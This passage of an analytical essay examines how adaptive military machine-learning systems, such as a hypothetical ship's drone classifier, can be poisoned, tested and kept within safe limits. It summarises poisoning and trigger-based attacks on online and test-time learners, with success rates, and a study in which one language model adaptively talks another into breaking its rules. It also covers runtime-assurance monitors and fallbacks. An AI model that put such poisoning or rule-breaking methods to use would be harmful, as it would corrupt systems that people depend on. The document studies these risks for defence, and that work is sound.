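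Kloft and Laskov also used real web traffic and 20 kinds of computer attack to test the case where an attacker supplies all the new data. The program had 250 training examples, and the attacker never had to plant more than 35% of that number to get an attack accepted as normal.

A cap on the attacker's share of the data is a reasonable assumption for a website with many honest users. At sea, gulls and light aircraft limit the opponent's share of all tracks, but every hostile drone belongs to the opponent, so an average taken over hostile drones includes no honest data to offset misleading data. The main restraint is that any drone the opponent sends to mislead the system may be lost without attacking anything.

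### What learning theory guarantees

Online learning algorithms come with mathematical guarantees that hold even if an enemy chooses the data. Most of these guarantees limit regret:

regret = the system's total loss − the total loss of the best single action in hindsight

Suppose a ship has two countermeasures and counts a loss of 1 whenever one fails. For EXP3, a standard algorithm for learning by trial, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give a bound on expected regret of

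√(7Tk log k)

where k is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. With two countermeasures and 100,000 engagements, the expected number of extra failures is at most about 985, or 1% of engagements. Over 100 engagements, the bound is 31, or 31%. A guarantee that becomes strong only after thousands of rounds has limited value in combat.

Low regret also means only that the system did nearly as well as the best fixed choice would have. If each countermeasure fails 60% of the time, a system with zero regret still fails 60% of the time.

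The guarantee is even weaker when the opponent reacts to the system's choices. Arora and colleagues point out that standard regret compares the system's action in each round with an alternative while holding the opponent's behaviour up to then fixed. An opponent who reacts would have behaved differently if the system had used the alternative all along.

Suppose the system chooses its first countermeasure by tossing a coin. If it uses A, the opponent studies the result and redesigns its missiles so that both countermeasures fail from then on. If it uses B, the opponent learns nothing and both keep working. Over 1,000 engagements, the system would fail about 500 times on average, while one that always used B would never fail. Yet standard regret is zero, because A and B would have done equally well in each engagement.

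Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret as the system's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had used the best fixed action from the start and the opponent had reacted to that action. They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory, because for any algorithm there is some such opponent against whom policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

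A guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent actions. The system then has to repeat one action for a whole block of rounds and update once per block, so that most of what it observes reflects the opponent's reaction to that action. Here too, the protection comes from learning more slowly, so the bound grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Ignoring constants, this raises the bound from 32 to 100 over 1,000 rounds. Limited memory might be realistic for a radar that reacts to the last few seconds of jamming, but not for a military that records every engagement and redesigns its weapons over several months.

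Designers can't always satisfy both standards. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that against some opponents, any sequence of actions with low standard regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. A claim that an adaptive weapon has "bounded regret" therefore means little unless it specifies which kind of regret and which kind of opponent.

### Poisoning experiments

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, found nearly optimal ways to poison a system that learns from a stream, even when the attacker can't see what data will arrive next. They treated the learner as a system to control and planned each step of the attack from the learner's current state. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) describes the attacker's basic trade-off, which is that larger changes to the data move the model closer to the attacker's goal but carry a larger penalty.

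Test-time adaptation, which updates a model on unlabelled inputs during use, has no analyst to catch a planted example. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked six such methods. The models processed corrupted ImageNet photographs in batches of 200 and used averages over each batch to rescale their internal signals. One image can therefore affect how the model labels the others. The attackers tried to make the model give a chosen wrong label to one photograph that they had not touched:

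| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | Success rate across the six methods |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58–81% |
| 10 | 93–99% |
| 20 | 100% |

In another test, the attackers tried to cause as many errors as possible. With 20 malicious images per batch, they raised the error rate on the untouched photographs from 47.8% to 79.0% for a method that only re-estimates the averages. A method's stability under natural change is poor evidence of its security. The same kind of method was the only one that never did worse than no adaptation in Press and colleagues' long test without an attacker, but it was the easiest of the six to attack in Wu and colleagues' targeted test. That attack was, however, aimed at the averages the method relies on.

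The attackers had big advantages. They knew the model's parameters, could see the other images in the batch and could usually set every pixel of their own images. On a dataset of much smaller images, attacks with 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. They assume an attacker who knows the original model but not its current parameters, can't see other users' data, and has to act while the model is adapting. When they tested existing attacks under these limits, the adaptive methods were "more robust than previously believed". But they also designed a stronger attack that works within the same limits. The attacker keeps a copy of the model and updates it using the system's answers, which worked about as well as having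 full access.

An opponent who captures a ship's equipment might know the original model, as in this study. But the opponent would rarely see the system's answers directly, and a drone's operator can change its flight path and shape but not each value in the radar data, so these success rates can't be applied to radar. An opponent might also control a larger share of the data. Most of the tracks in a large raid could be hostile, while Wu and colleagues needed to control only 5% of a batch of ImageNet photographs to succeed more than 90% of the time.

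### An opponent that keeps adapting

A frozen model can't be poisoned in service, but an opponent can keep looking for its weaknesses. In *CLaaS*, a study of language models, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a set of complicated rules and had a second model try to talk it into breaking them. When the attacker adapted its approach and the defender did not, the defender's compliance with the rules fell from 54.3% to 27.2%.

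Defenders did better after training on 100 of these conversations. Three methods that updated a small adapter raised final compliance to 43.9%, 49.0% and 75.2%. Giving the model examples of earlier conversations without changing its parameters did not help, and compliance ended at 24.1%.

This is useful evidence that learning can be a defence as well as a weakness, but the developers of the training system ran the study themselves, on only one small civilian model. The defender also had a checker that scored every response and that the attacker could not influence. Combat systems usually lack such a checker. A learning jammer, for example, scores itself by the radar's reaction, which the opponent controls. A radar crew that pretended to lose the aircraft could teach the jammer that a useless technique works.

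Another option is to prepare a model for deception and then freeze it, as Panda and colleagues did with a simulated drone under false satellite signals. All the adaptation took place before use, in 2.35 hours on a desktop graphics card, and the drone's policy for choosing actions then stayed fixed. The near-perfect success rates against a constant position error are therefore evidence for better training before deployment, not for learning during a mission. Success meant reaching the destination within 500 steps, so these rates do not show that the drone avoided every collision.

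In a harder test, the false signals gradually made obstacles seem further away than they were. Most policies still reached the destination, so the researchers compared how efficiently they flew. The specially trained policy needed up to about 22% fewer steps than the best existing protected method. It also had the smallest gap between its apparent and actual distance from obstacles, though the gap did not disappear.

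### Defences and what they cost

Besides limiting each observation's influence, designers can use a measure of the typical value that extreme values hardly affect. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a method called MedBN, which replaces the batch average with statistics based on the median, the middle value. Suppose the speeds of ordinary drones follow a bell curve around 50 metres per second with a standard deviation of 5. If an opponent plants observations of 20 that make up 10% of the batch, the average falls to 47 but the median only to 49.3. However, the median also responds weakly to a real change, such as a new drone model that makes up a minority of the drones. If 40% of the drones really fly at 20, the average is 38 but the median is still about 45.

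Wu and colleagues measured the cost of a similar defence. They combined the averages from training with those from the current batch:

average used = 0.6 × training average + 0.4 × batch average

They also used the training averages alone in the last few layers of the network. Together, the two changes cut the attack's success rate by about 50% on the standard model, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Giving the training averages more than 60% of the weight reduced accuracy. The researchers warn that an attacker with more malicious images may still succeed.

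Su and colleagues identify other promising defences, including learning only from confident answers, using a moving average of the model's parameters and randomly restoring some parameters to their original values. The last two deliberately limit how much the model adapts. Learning only from confident answers would help little with the ship's new drone, because the classifier confidently labels it as a bird.

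Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed four standard defences and found that how well they work against a realistic attacker depends on how easy the learning problem is. This suggests that measuring propeller signatures could make the ship's classifier harder to poison, because drones and birds would be easier to separate, though nobody has tested this for radar.

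Data provenance means recording where each example came from and who labelled it, and training only on examples that pass a check. None of these studies measured how much this slows learning, but the ship example gives an idea. If the crew can confirm only one drone in fifty, the system needs 3,450 drones instead of 69 to adjust halfway to a real change in speed. At one drone an hour, that takes nearly five months. Provenance checks can also miss deception, because they can show that a recording is authentic and contains a drone, but not that the opponent flew the drone slowly to mislead the system.

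A held-back check tests each update on labelled examples that the learning program never sees, and rejects the update if the score drops. The main drawback is that it needs many labelled examples. If the classifier catches 79% of drones, a test on 100 held-back drones has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and even with 1,000 it is about 2.5. If the check allows each nightly update to score one point lower than the previous version, the classifier could lose ten points in ten nights, so testers should compare every update with the original version too.

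Even a large held-back test would miss some poisoning. Earlier attacks lowered a model's accuracy overall or on a whole class, which made them easy to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes the model misclassify only inputs with a particular trigger, while its other answers look normal. If none of the held-back drones has the trigger, the attack won't change the score.

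Kloft and Laskov analyse a check that monitors the false-alarm rate instead. If the rate exceeds a set limit, the program reloads a safe earlier version and temporarily stops learning. If the limit is 1% and the opponent plants 10% of the data, the expected shift in the ship's average stays below about 1.2 metres per second. But an opponent who can cause enough false alarms can switch off the ship's learning when they choose, such as just before introducing a new drone.

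## Why test results expire when the system changes

A test score applies only to the version that was tested. After an update, a few hundred labelled tracks are enough to estimate roughly whether the classifier is still right about 95% of the time. Showing that it almost never makes a dangerous mistake is much harder.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the dangerous mistake is that the ship's system recommends firing at a light aircraft, and that this happens with probability p each time such an aircraft appears. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence choose n so that a system with failure rate p would get through only 5% of the time:

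(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of trials needed is about 3 ÷ p, so showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. The 95% means that a system that fails once in 100 trials or more often would have at most about a 5% chance of completing this many trials without a failure. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

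These are minimum numbers. If the system fails once, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

In the invented ship example, the test set contained 2,000 light aircraft. Suppose the classifier mislabelled 80 of them but the system never recommended firing at one. That result supports a failure rate below about 1 in 670 for that version of the system and for aircraft like those in the recordings.

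The calculation also needs two assumptions that *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* states. The person or system judging the trials must recognize every failure and report no false ones, and each case must be as likely to appear in the test as in use. Combat data often violate both, because ground truth is scarce and the opponent chooses many of the cases.

### The original arguments

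Engineers faced this problem long before weapons used machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

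Butler and Finelli tried to predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improved as programmers removed its faults. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which programmers removed six faults from one program and its failure rate per input fell from 98% to below 0.1%. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

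Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different calculation. If nothing is known about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing, then

probability of running for a further time t without failing = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. Without other evidence, someone who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure.

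Few people would demand a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours from a ship's track classifier. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a simpler, more conservative design might be safer against its own faults but weaker against an enemy. Testing an adaptive system is a problem even at much more modest reliability levels, because 2,995 trials are a lot if engineers have to repeat them every month.

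Littlewood and Strigini also explained why a repair weakens earlier evidence. A failed repair can add a new fault as well as leave the old one in place, and there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They thought the only way to be confident in a repaired program was to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. They were writing about a programmer changing a few lines of code, but retraining a neural network can change every parameter.

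### Starting the count again

According to *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022), under the usual statistical methods any change to a system, or to how people use it, invalidates the earlier evidence. If the ship's testers follow this rule, the more often the classifier changes, the less they can ever claim about it.

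The ship sees 240 tracks a day, of which 48 are light aircraft. Suppose the crew can confirm every one of them and the system never recommends firing at any. The table gives the strongest claim that service experience can support by the time the next update arrives:

| Time between updates | Light aircraft seen | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8,640 | Below about 1 in 2,900 |
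| 15 days | 720 | Below about 1 in 240 |
| 1 day | 48 | Below about 1 in 17 |

These claims become available just as the version they describe goes out of service. The new version starts with no record of its own.

Recordings reduce this problem. Engineers can repeat part of the test in minutes, at almost no cost, by running the 2,000 recorded light aircraft through the new classifier. Restarting is expensive when a trial needs live aircraft, a crew or an opponent's radar that responds. It is also expensive when engineers updated the classifier because conditions had changed, since the old recordings contain few examples of the new conditions.

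A system that learns during a mission keeps changing, so testers can't accumulate trials on a fixed version. Butler and Finelli wrote in a footnote that if the failure rate varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, each time starting the system in a random state it could have reached by then. For the ship, that means testing the classifier as it might be after one day at sea, after ten days and after a hundred, for many different voyages. They concluded that if testing is infeasible for a system with a constant failure rate, it is no more feasible for one with a changing rate.

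### Why independent trials are hard to get

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose testers fly 30 sorties with a light aircraft and record ten tracks on each. If weather, route and aircraft type stay the same throughout a sortie, all ten tracks may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 tracks provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and support a claim of about 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 100.

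*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develop methods that support cautious claims about reliability when tests may be correlated because they resemble one another too much. These methods can't provide information about situations that the testers never sampled.

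An opponent can also make test results out of date by looking for situations in which the system fails. Suppose a particular drone shape always defeats the classifier and makes up 0.5% of the drones that testers might try. It has a 22% chance of not appearing in 299 trials. If it doesn't appear and nothing else fails, the testers can correctly claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, since the true rate is 1 in 200. But an opponent who discovers the shape can use it for every drone, which raises the failure rate to 100%.

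The claim was true of the mix of drones in the test, but the opponent changed the mix. More trials with the old mix, however many, would not have protected the ship unless they revealed the shape. An opponent who reacts also makes later cases depend on earlier results. If the system is learning too, each trial changes both sides before the next one begins.

### Rerunning old tests and comparing versions

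Retesting from scratch after every update seems wasteful when the new version is nearly the same as the old one, so engineers try to carry some of the evidence forward. The simplest way is to rerun a stored collection of tests, called a regression suite. This shows whether the new classifier fails on a gull that the old one recognized.

For mechanical products, a series of small changes can build up strong evidence of reliability. Engineers replace one weak part, show that the new part is better, and use a simple model of the whole product to show that nothing else has become worse. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning only where the interactions between parts are simple and well understood. They report that in some large software systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The reasoning suits neural networks poorly because their parameters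 don't have separate functions that engineers could test one at a time.

A regression suite also tests only the cases stored in it. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that machine-learning failures can lie between the test points of a conventional plan, and says that regression tests of systems that keep learning must cover worst-case as well as average performance. A classifier could pass every test in a suite recorded before the new drones appeared and still miss all of those drones.

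Paired comparison gets more from the same cases. Testers run both versions on every track and look only at the tracks where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose the old version gets 9,500 of 10,000 tracks right and the new one gets 9,550. Whether this is convincing depends on how often they disagree:

| | New version fixes | New version breaks | Net gain | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
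| Versions mostly agree | 75 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| Versions often disagree | 450 | 400 | 50 | 29 |

The chance variation in the gain is the square root of the number of disagreements. The gain in the top row is five times that size, so it is almost certainly real for tracks like these. The gain in the bottom row could be luck, and the new version gets 400 cases wrong that operators had learned to rely on the old version to get right. These cases are called negative flips.

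The method is less useful for rare failures. If neither version recommends firing at any of the 2,000 light aircraft, there are no disagreements to count. One version could be ten times more dangerous than the other, and the comparison would probably not reveal it. The new version could also be better than the old one and still not be good enough.

### Counting the old version's record

Bayesian statistics is a formal way to give the old version's record some weight. An assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for how often the system fails, and updates it with each test result. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that using everything learned about the old version as the prior for the new one gives results that are too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better.

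Suppose, for example, that the old version has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail in one case out of ten. Without the flaw, it fails in one case out of 10,000. A version with the flaw would almost never pass 100 tests in a row, so if the old version does, its expected failure rate is about 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose the new version is better because the flaw, if present, causes a failure only once in 100 cases. This also makes the flaw harder to find, because a flawed version now has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests. After 100 passes, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 2,000. An assessor who used the old version's prior would calculate 1 in 10,000 and underestimate the rate by a factor of five.

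Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues look for a claim that remains valid under the most pessimistic prior consistent with what the assessor knows. They assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old one with probability φ, no matter how safe the old one was. If the old version has an extremely long failure-free record and the new one passes n tests, the lowest justified confidence that it meets a required failure rate p is

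φ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

Here ε is a stricter failure rate that the assessor has some prior reason to think the system meets. With φ at 90%, p at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1 in 10,000, confidence is 90% before any new tests and reaches 95% after 830. Testing from scratch would take 2,995 tests to reach 95%, but the two 95% figures don't mean quite the same thing, because the one reached after 830 tests depends on the assessor's beliefs.

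The words "no matter how safe the old one was" are essential. In earlier work, the researchers assumed only that the new version was better with probability φ overall. A very long perfect record for the old version could then reduce confidence in the new one, because the record made it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and the assumption allowed the new version to be worse in exactly that case.

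Their stronger assumption is reasonable if the new system is the old one plus an independent monitor that can only prevent failures. The new system then fails only in cases where the old one would have failed too. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because it can introduce failures the old version never had.

Engineers would have to estimate φ from their record of earlier updates. If they start with no opinion about a method and it succeeds all n times, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), a standard result that Littlewood and Strigini apply to software development. Eight successful updates in a row give 90%, while reaching 99% takes 98. Someone also has to establish that each update succeeded, which brings back the problem of testing for rare failures. The estimate also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of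 no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

### How a test set wears out

The held-back examples that guard against poisoned updates could also serve as a standard test for every version. But the set becomes less useful with repeated testing, even if nobody copies any tracks from it.

Suppose engineers produce 20 different versions, each of which fails in 1% of cases, and put each through the 299-trial test. Any one version has only a 5% chance of passing, but if their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The engineers would probably field a version that passed, believing it was safe.

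Testers can correct for this if they know how many attempts there will be. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5% with 20 versions, they must require each version to pass 597 cases without a failure, instead of 299. This is feasible, but it works only if the engineers learn nothing from a rejection except that the version failed. If they see which tracks caused the failure, they can fix the errors on those tracks and leave similar errors on others.

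The same thing happens with ordinary accuracy scores. A classifier that truly catches 79% of drones will typically score within 1.3 percentage points of that in a test on 1,000 drones. The best of 20 equally good versions, again with unrelated errors, would score about 81.4% on average. The apparent gain of 2.4 points would disappear on fresh data. Versions that descend from one another tend to make the same mistakes, so the false gain is often smaller in practice.

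Replacing the set regularly solves this but requires new labelled tracks. Choosing the tracks is also difficult. According to the guidebook, a test set too similar to the training data cannot show what happens in unfamiliar conditions, while one too different may make the model fail without telling testers much about it. Researchers are still working on ways to measure the right degree of difference. A wartime navy has another reason to replace the set, because protected tracks from last year don't include drones that have appeared since.

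### Simulators and tests of the learning rule

A simulator can run 29,956 trials overnight and repeat them after every update, but it is hard to know how far the results apply outside it. Relying on them in the field means assuming that they carry over. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle any such assumption, which is to count the system as failing whenever the assumption is false.

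Suppose simulator tests support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but one real track in 200 behaves in a way the simulator does not reproduce. If every such track counts as a failure, the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 196. Nearly all of that comes from the tracks the simulator does not reproduce, so running it for another week would barely lower the limit. Even showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one real track in 200 behaves this way would take 598 real tracks with no mismatch.

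Simulation also makes it more practical to test and approve the learning rule itself instead of each model it produces. But each trial is then an entire voyage, with its own weather, traffic and sequence of updates. To claim that learning goes badly wrong on fewer than 1 voyage in 100, testers need 299 independent voyages without such a failure. Press and colleagues' long test of adaptation methods used nine runs at each level of difficulty. If a method completed all nine without collapsing, that would support only the claim that it collapses on fewer than 28% of similar runs.

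The simulated voyages must also resemble real ones, including what the opponent does to influence the learning. Regular resets would reduce the amount of testing needed. If the system is reset every day, for example, it can accumulate no more than a day of bad updates, and testers can simulate days instead of months.

### What a proof about a neural network can cover

Testing examines some inputs, while formal verification uses mathematics to establish a property for every input in a defined range. A small example shows how. Suppose a network decides between "bird" and "drone" with this score, where x and y are two rescaled measurements and a positive score means "bird":

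score = 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, y) − 0.5

For one recorded gull, x and y are both 1, so the score is 0.5. Radar noise could put x anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and y anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. The score is lowest when x is smallest and y is largest, which gives 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. This lowest score is still positive, so the label stays "bird" for all of the infinitely many combinations in these ranges.

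Suppose an update changes the first weight from 2 to 1.8. The network still labels the recorded gull correctly, with a score of 0.3, so an ordinary test on that gull would not reveal the change. But the lowest score in the range is now −0.08, so the proven property is false. A proof about one set of weights may not hold for another.

Engineers can sometimes prove a property for a range of weights as well as inputs. For example, if the first weight stays between 1.9 and 2.1, the lowest score is 0.01 and the label is safe. This would let a system adapt a little without invalidating the proof. But the permitted range may be very narrow, and in a network with many layers, small changes in early weights can add up to large changes in the result.

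The other limitation is size, because each max(0, ...) unit is either on or off and an exact proof may have to consider every combination. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90. Verification programs can rule out most of them without checking each one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

Faster methods track only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, not how quantities are related, so they can fail to prove properties that are true. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, such a method may calculate that x − x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero. These errors build up from layer to layer. According to the guidebook, computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters. It recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests and says they can bound a trained model's worst-case errors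 only in some cases.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the real purpose. A proof needs a precise specification, such as "The label does not change if the measured speed is wrong by one metre per second." "The system labels a track hostile only if it is hostile" is not precise, because hostility depends on who controls an aircraft and what they intend. A lost aircraft and an attacking one can produce identical radar measurements, so no formula using only those measurements can tell them apart.

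Engineers can specify substitute rules, such as never recommending fire at a track above a certain height. Such a rule may be useful and provable, but somebody still has to judge whether it protects the right aircraft. A proof that small measurement errors do not change a label can also apply to a wrong label. For example, the classifier might provably keep labeling the new, slow drone a "bird" under any realistic amount of radar noise.

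Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. Engineers of physical products can allow for whatever the description leaves out by adding a safety margin, such as making a beam thicker than the calculation requires, but software often has no equivalent.

### What the Pentagon's guidebook proposes

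The Department of Defense guidebook says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It gives five technical reasons: outputs are unpredictable in practice, small input changes can have large effects, some models are too complex or opaque to understand, the models have very many parameters, and their behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. Rapid changes to the systems under test make these problems worse.

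Even in comprehensive testing of a complicated system, testers measured performance only at selected points and estimated what happened in between. This works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as sudden changes near the speed of sound. The guidebook says that in most cases no theory predicts where a learning system's behaviour will change suddenly. Standard statistical test designs therefore tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are.

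Its main proposal is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Conventional test designs may be adequate for the average. Testers should search for the worst cases, using the result of each trial to choose the next. This is closer to what an opponent does than random sampling is, but a search that finds no failure doesn't provide a failure rate. The available search tools also require an accredited simulator.

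The guidebook also lists methods for cases without ground truth. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If testers rotate a recorded track so that the bird flies north instead of east, the label should stay the same. But a classifier that labels everything "bird" would also pass this test. Differential testing compares the outputs of several models, so it would miss the error if all of them called the new drone a bird.

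Combinatorial testing covers combinations of conditions with relatively few tests. Ten conditions, such as sea state and rainfall, with four settings each have more than a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. Those tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings coincide.

Other proposals concern organization more than mathematics. Testers should join a project while developers are still choosing data and models, help write testable requirements, and keep working after the system enters service. When engineers change a fielded model, they may have to update the test data and verify the model again, and the system may need new certification under the department's rules for autonomous weapons. According to the guidebook, costs and schedules will grow as a result, and programs will have to keep test teams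 and equipment that they would normally cut back once a system is in service.

These proposals are sensible, but the guidebook does not give a number of trials or a statistical rule for deciding when old results still count. It says that an evaluation must apply beyond the tested versions of a model and that this may require a wider set of evidence. The guidebook is also only guidance. The Department of Defense's undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that formally approved policy is not yet available and refers readers to the guidebook in the meantime.

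### Who would do the testing

American military testing has traditionally had two stages. Developmental testers check whether a system meets its technical specifications, and operational testers then check whether ordinary users can carry out a mission with it under realistic conditions. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Although this process suits an aircraft that changes every few years, it does not suit a classifier that changes every few weeks.

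The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for developing, buying and maintaining AI. It also judged the department unprepared for continuous updates. One speaker told the reviewers that testers were "not classically trained to do this".

Retesting is even harder near the front, because commercial tools for updating models are usually designed for a fast, permanent connection to a data centre, which forward units are likely to lose in a crisis. The National Academies concluded that some units would probably need their own computers and trained staff to retrain and retest models in the field. Such units would have the least time, data and independent help when they most needed an update.

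Live testing is also scarce. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing flies more than 1,900 test missions a year across an average of 90 aircraft, according to the National Academies. If it devoted all of those missions to a single system, and each mission provided one independent trial, the 2,995 trials needed to support a 1-in-1,000 claim would take about 19 months.

In May 2025, three months after the guidebook appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. This office, which did not write the guidebook, oversees operational tests and reports on them to the defence secretary and Congress, while the armed services carry out most of the tests themselves. The order left fewer people outside the services to review test plans and results, at a time when each adaptive system could require a new review after every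 update.

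## Keeping a learning component within safe limits

When testers can't fully check every new version of a learning component, engineers can make safety depend less on that component. They usually do this with runtime assurance, in which the learning component proposes each action, a simpler monitor checks it, and a trusted fallback takes over before the system crosses a safety limit.

Suppose the ship in the running example launches a small quadcopter to photograph slow tracks, and a learning program steers it. The quadcopter must stay out of a civilian air corridor. Proving that no version of the program will ever steer into the corridor would be very hard. It is much easier to build a monitor that stops the quadcopter before it enters, whatever the program does.

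### The monitor, the switching rule and the fallback

Simplex is the best-known design. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes its switching rule as a choice between two commands:

command sent = the learned command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set

command sent = the fallback command, otherwise

The monitor applies this rule at every time step. Defining the safe set is difficult, because a system can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. The safe set therefore contains only states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on.

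The fallback must also end in a safe state. For example, a quadcopter can stop and hover, and an aeroplane can circle in a clear area.

Designers then have to choose when the learning program gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the quadcopter is back in the safe set, and it still steers for the corridor, the quadcopter will shuttle back and forth at the boundary. A "latched" design keeps the fallback in control until a specified release condition is met. Other designs change the learned command only as much as safety requires, for example by turning the quadcopter to fly along the edge of the corridor.

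### Calculating the switching boundary

If the quadcopter flies straight at the corridor at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it needs

stopping distance = v² ÷ 2a

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, this is 50 metres. But the monitor takes time to detect the problem and switch, and the program might accelerate towards the corridor in the meantime. A tailwind could weaken the braking, and the measured position could be wrong. Each allowance moves the boundary further out:

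| What the calculation allows for | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|
| Braking only | 50 m |
| Half a second to react | 60 m |
| Full acceleration towards the corridor during that half second | 71 m |
| Braking reduced to 3 m/s² and a position error of 5 m | 96 m |

The guarantee holds whatever the program has learned, because the allowance for acceleration covers the worst command the motors can carry out. The distances grow quickly with speed, and at 40 metres per second the last figure rises to about 320 metres. A wide margin also prevents the quadcopter from approaching and photographing tracks near the corridor.

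Many vehicles are too complicated for such a formula. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state and check that it stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe. This works better when the surroundings change, but longer forecasts are less accurate, and the simulation checks only separate points along the path. For a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second, half-second steps put those points 10 metres apart.

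Both methods depend on a model of the vehicle. If ice on the propellers reduced braking to 2 metres per second squared, a quadcopter that switched at 96 metres would end up about 35 metres inside the corridor.

### What testers still have to verify

Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. This is a big advantage for an adaptive system, because evidence about an unchanged monitor and fallback can remain valid through many updates. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller, even with runtime assurance.

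Their claim holds fully only if the proof covers every command that the learning program could give. If testers have only measured how often the monitor and fallback fail, an update can still make the system more dangerous. Suppose the monitor and fallback fail 1 in every 1,000 times the quadcopter needs them. If the program heads for the corridor once in 100 flights, the quadcopter enters it about once in 100,000 flights. If a bad update raises that to 50 times per flight, the quadcopter enters the corridor on about 1 flight in 20.

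Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would still take 2,995 trials without a failure, but testers wouldn't have to repeat them after each update. The trials would have to include the unusual speeds and angles that a future version might produce. Testers would also have to look for weaknesses that the program and the monitor share. For example, if both use the same satellite-navigation receiver, a false signal can give both the wrong position.

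The Department of Defense guidebook warns that runtime assurance adds new ways to fail and can make failures harder to diagnose. Testers have to check that the system switches promptly both to the fallback and back, that the fallback can carry out the mission adequately, that the parts do not interact harmfully, and that the available power and cooling can support the extra computing.

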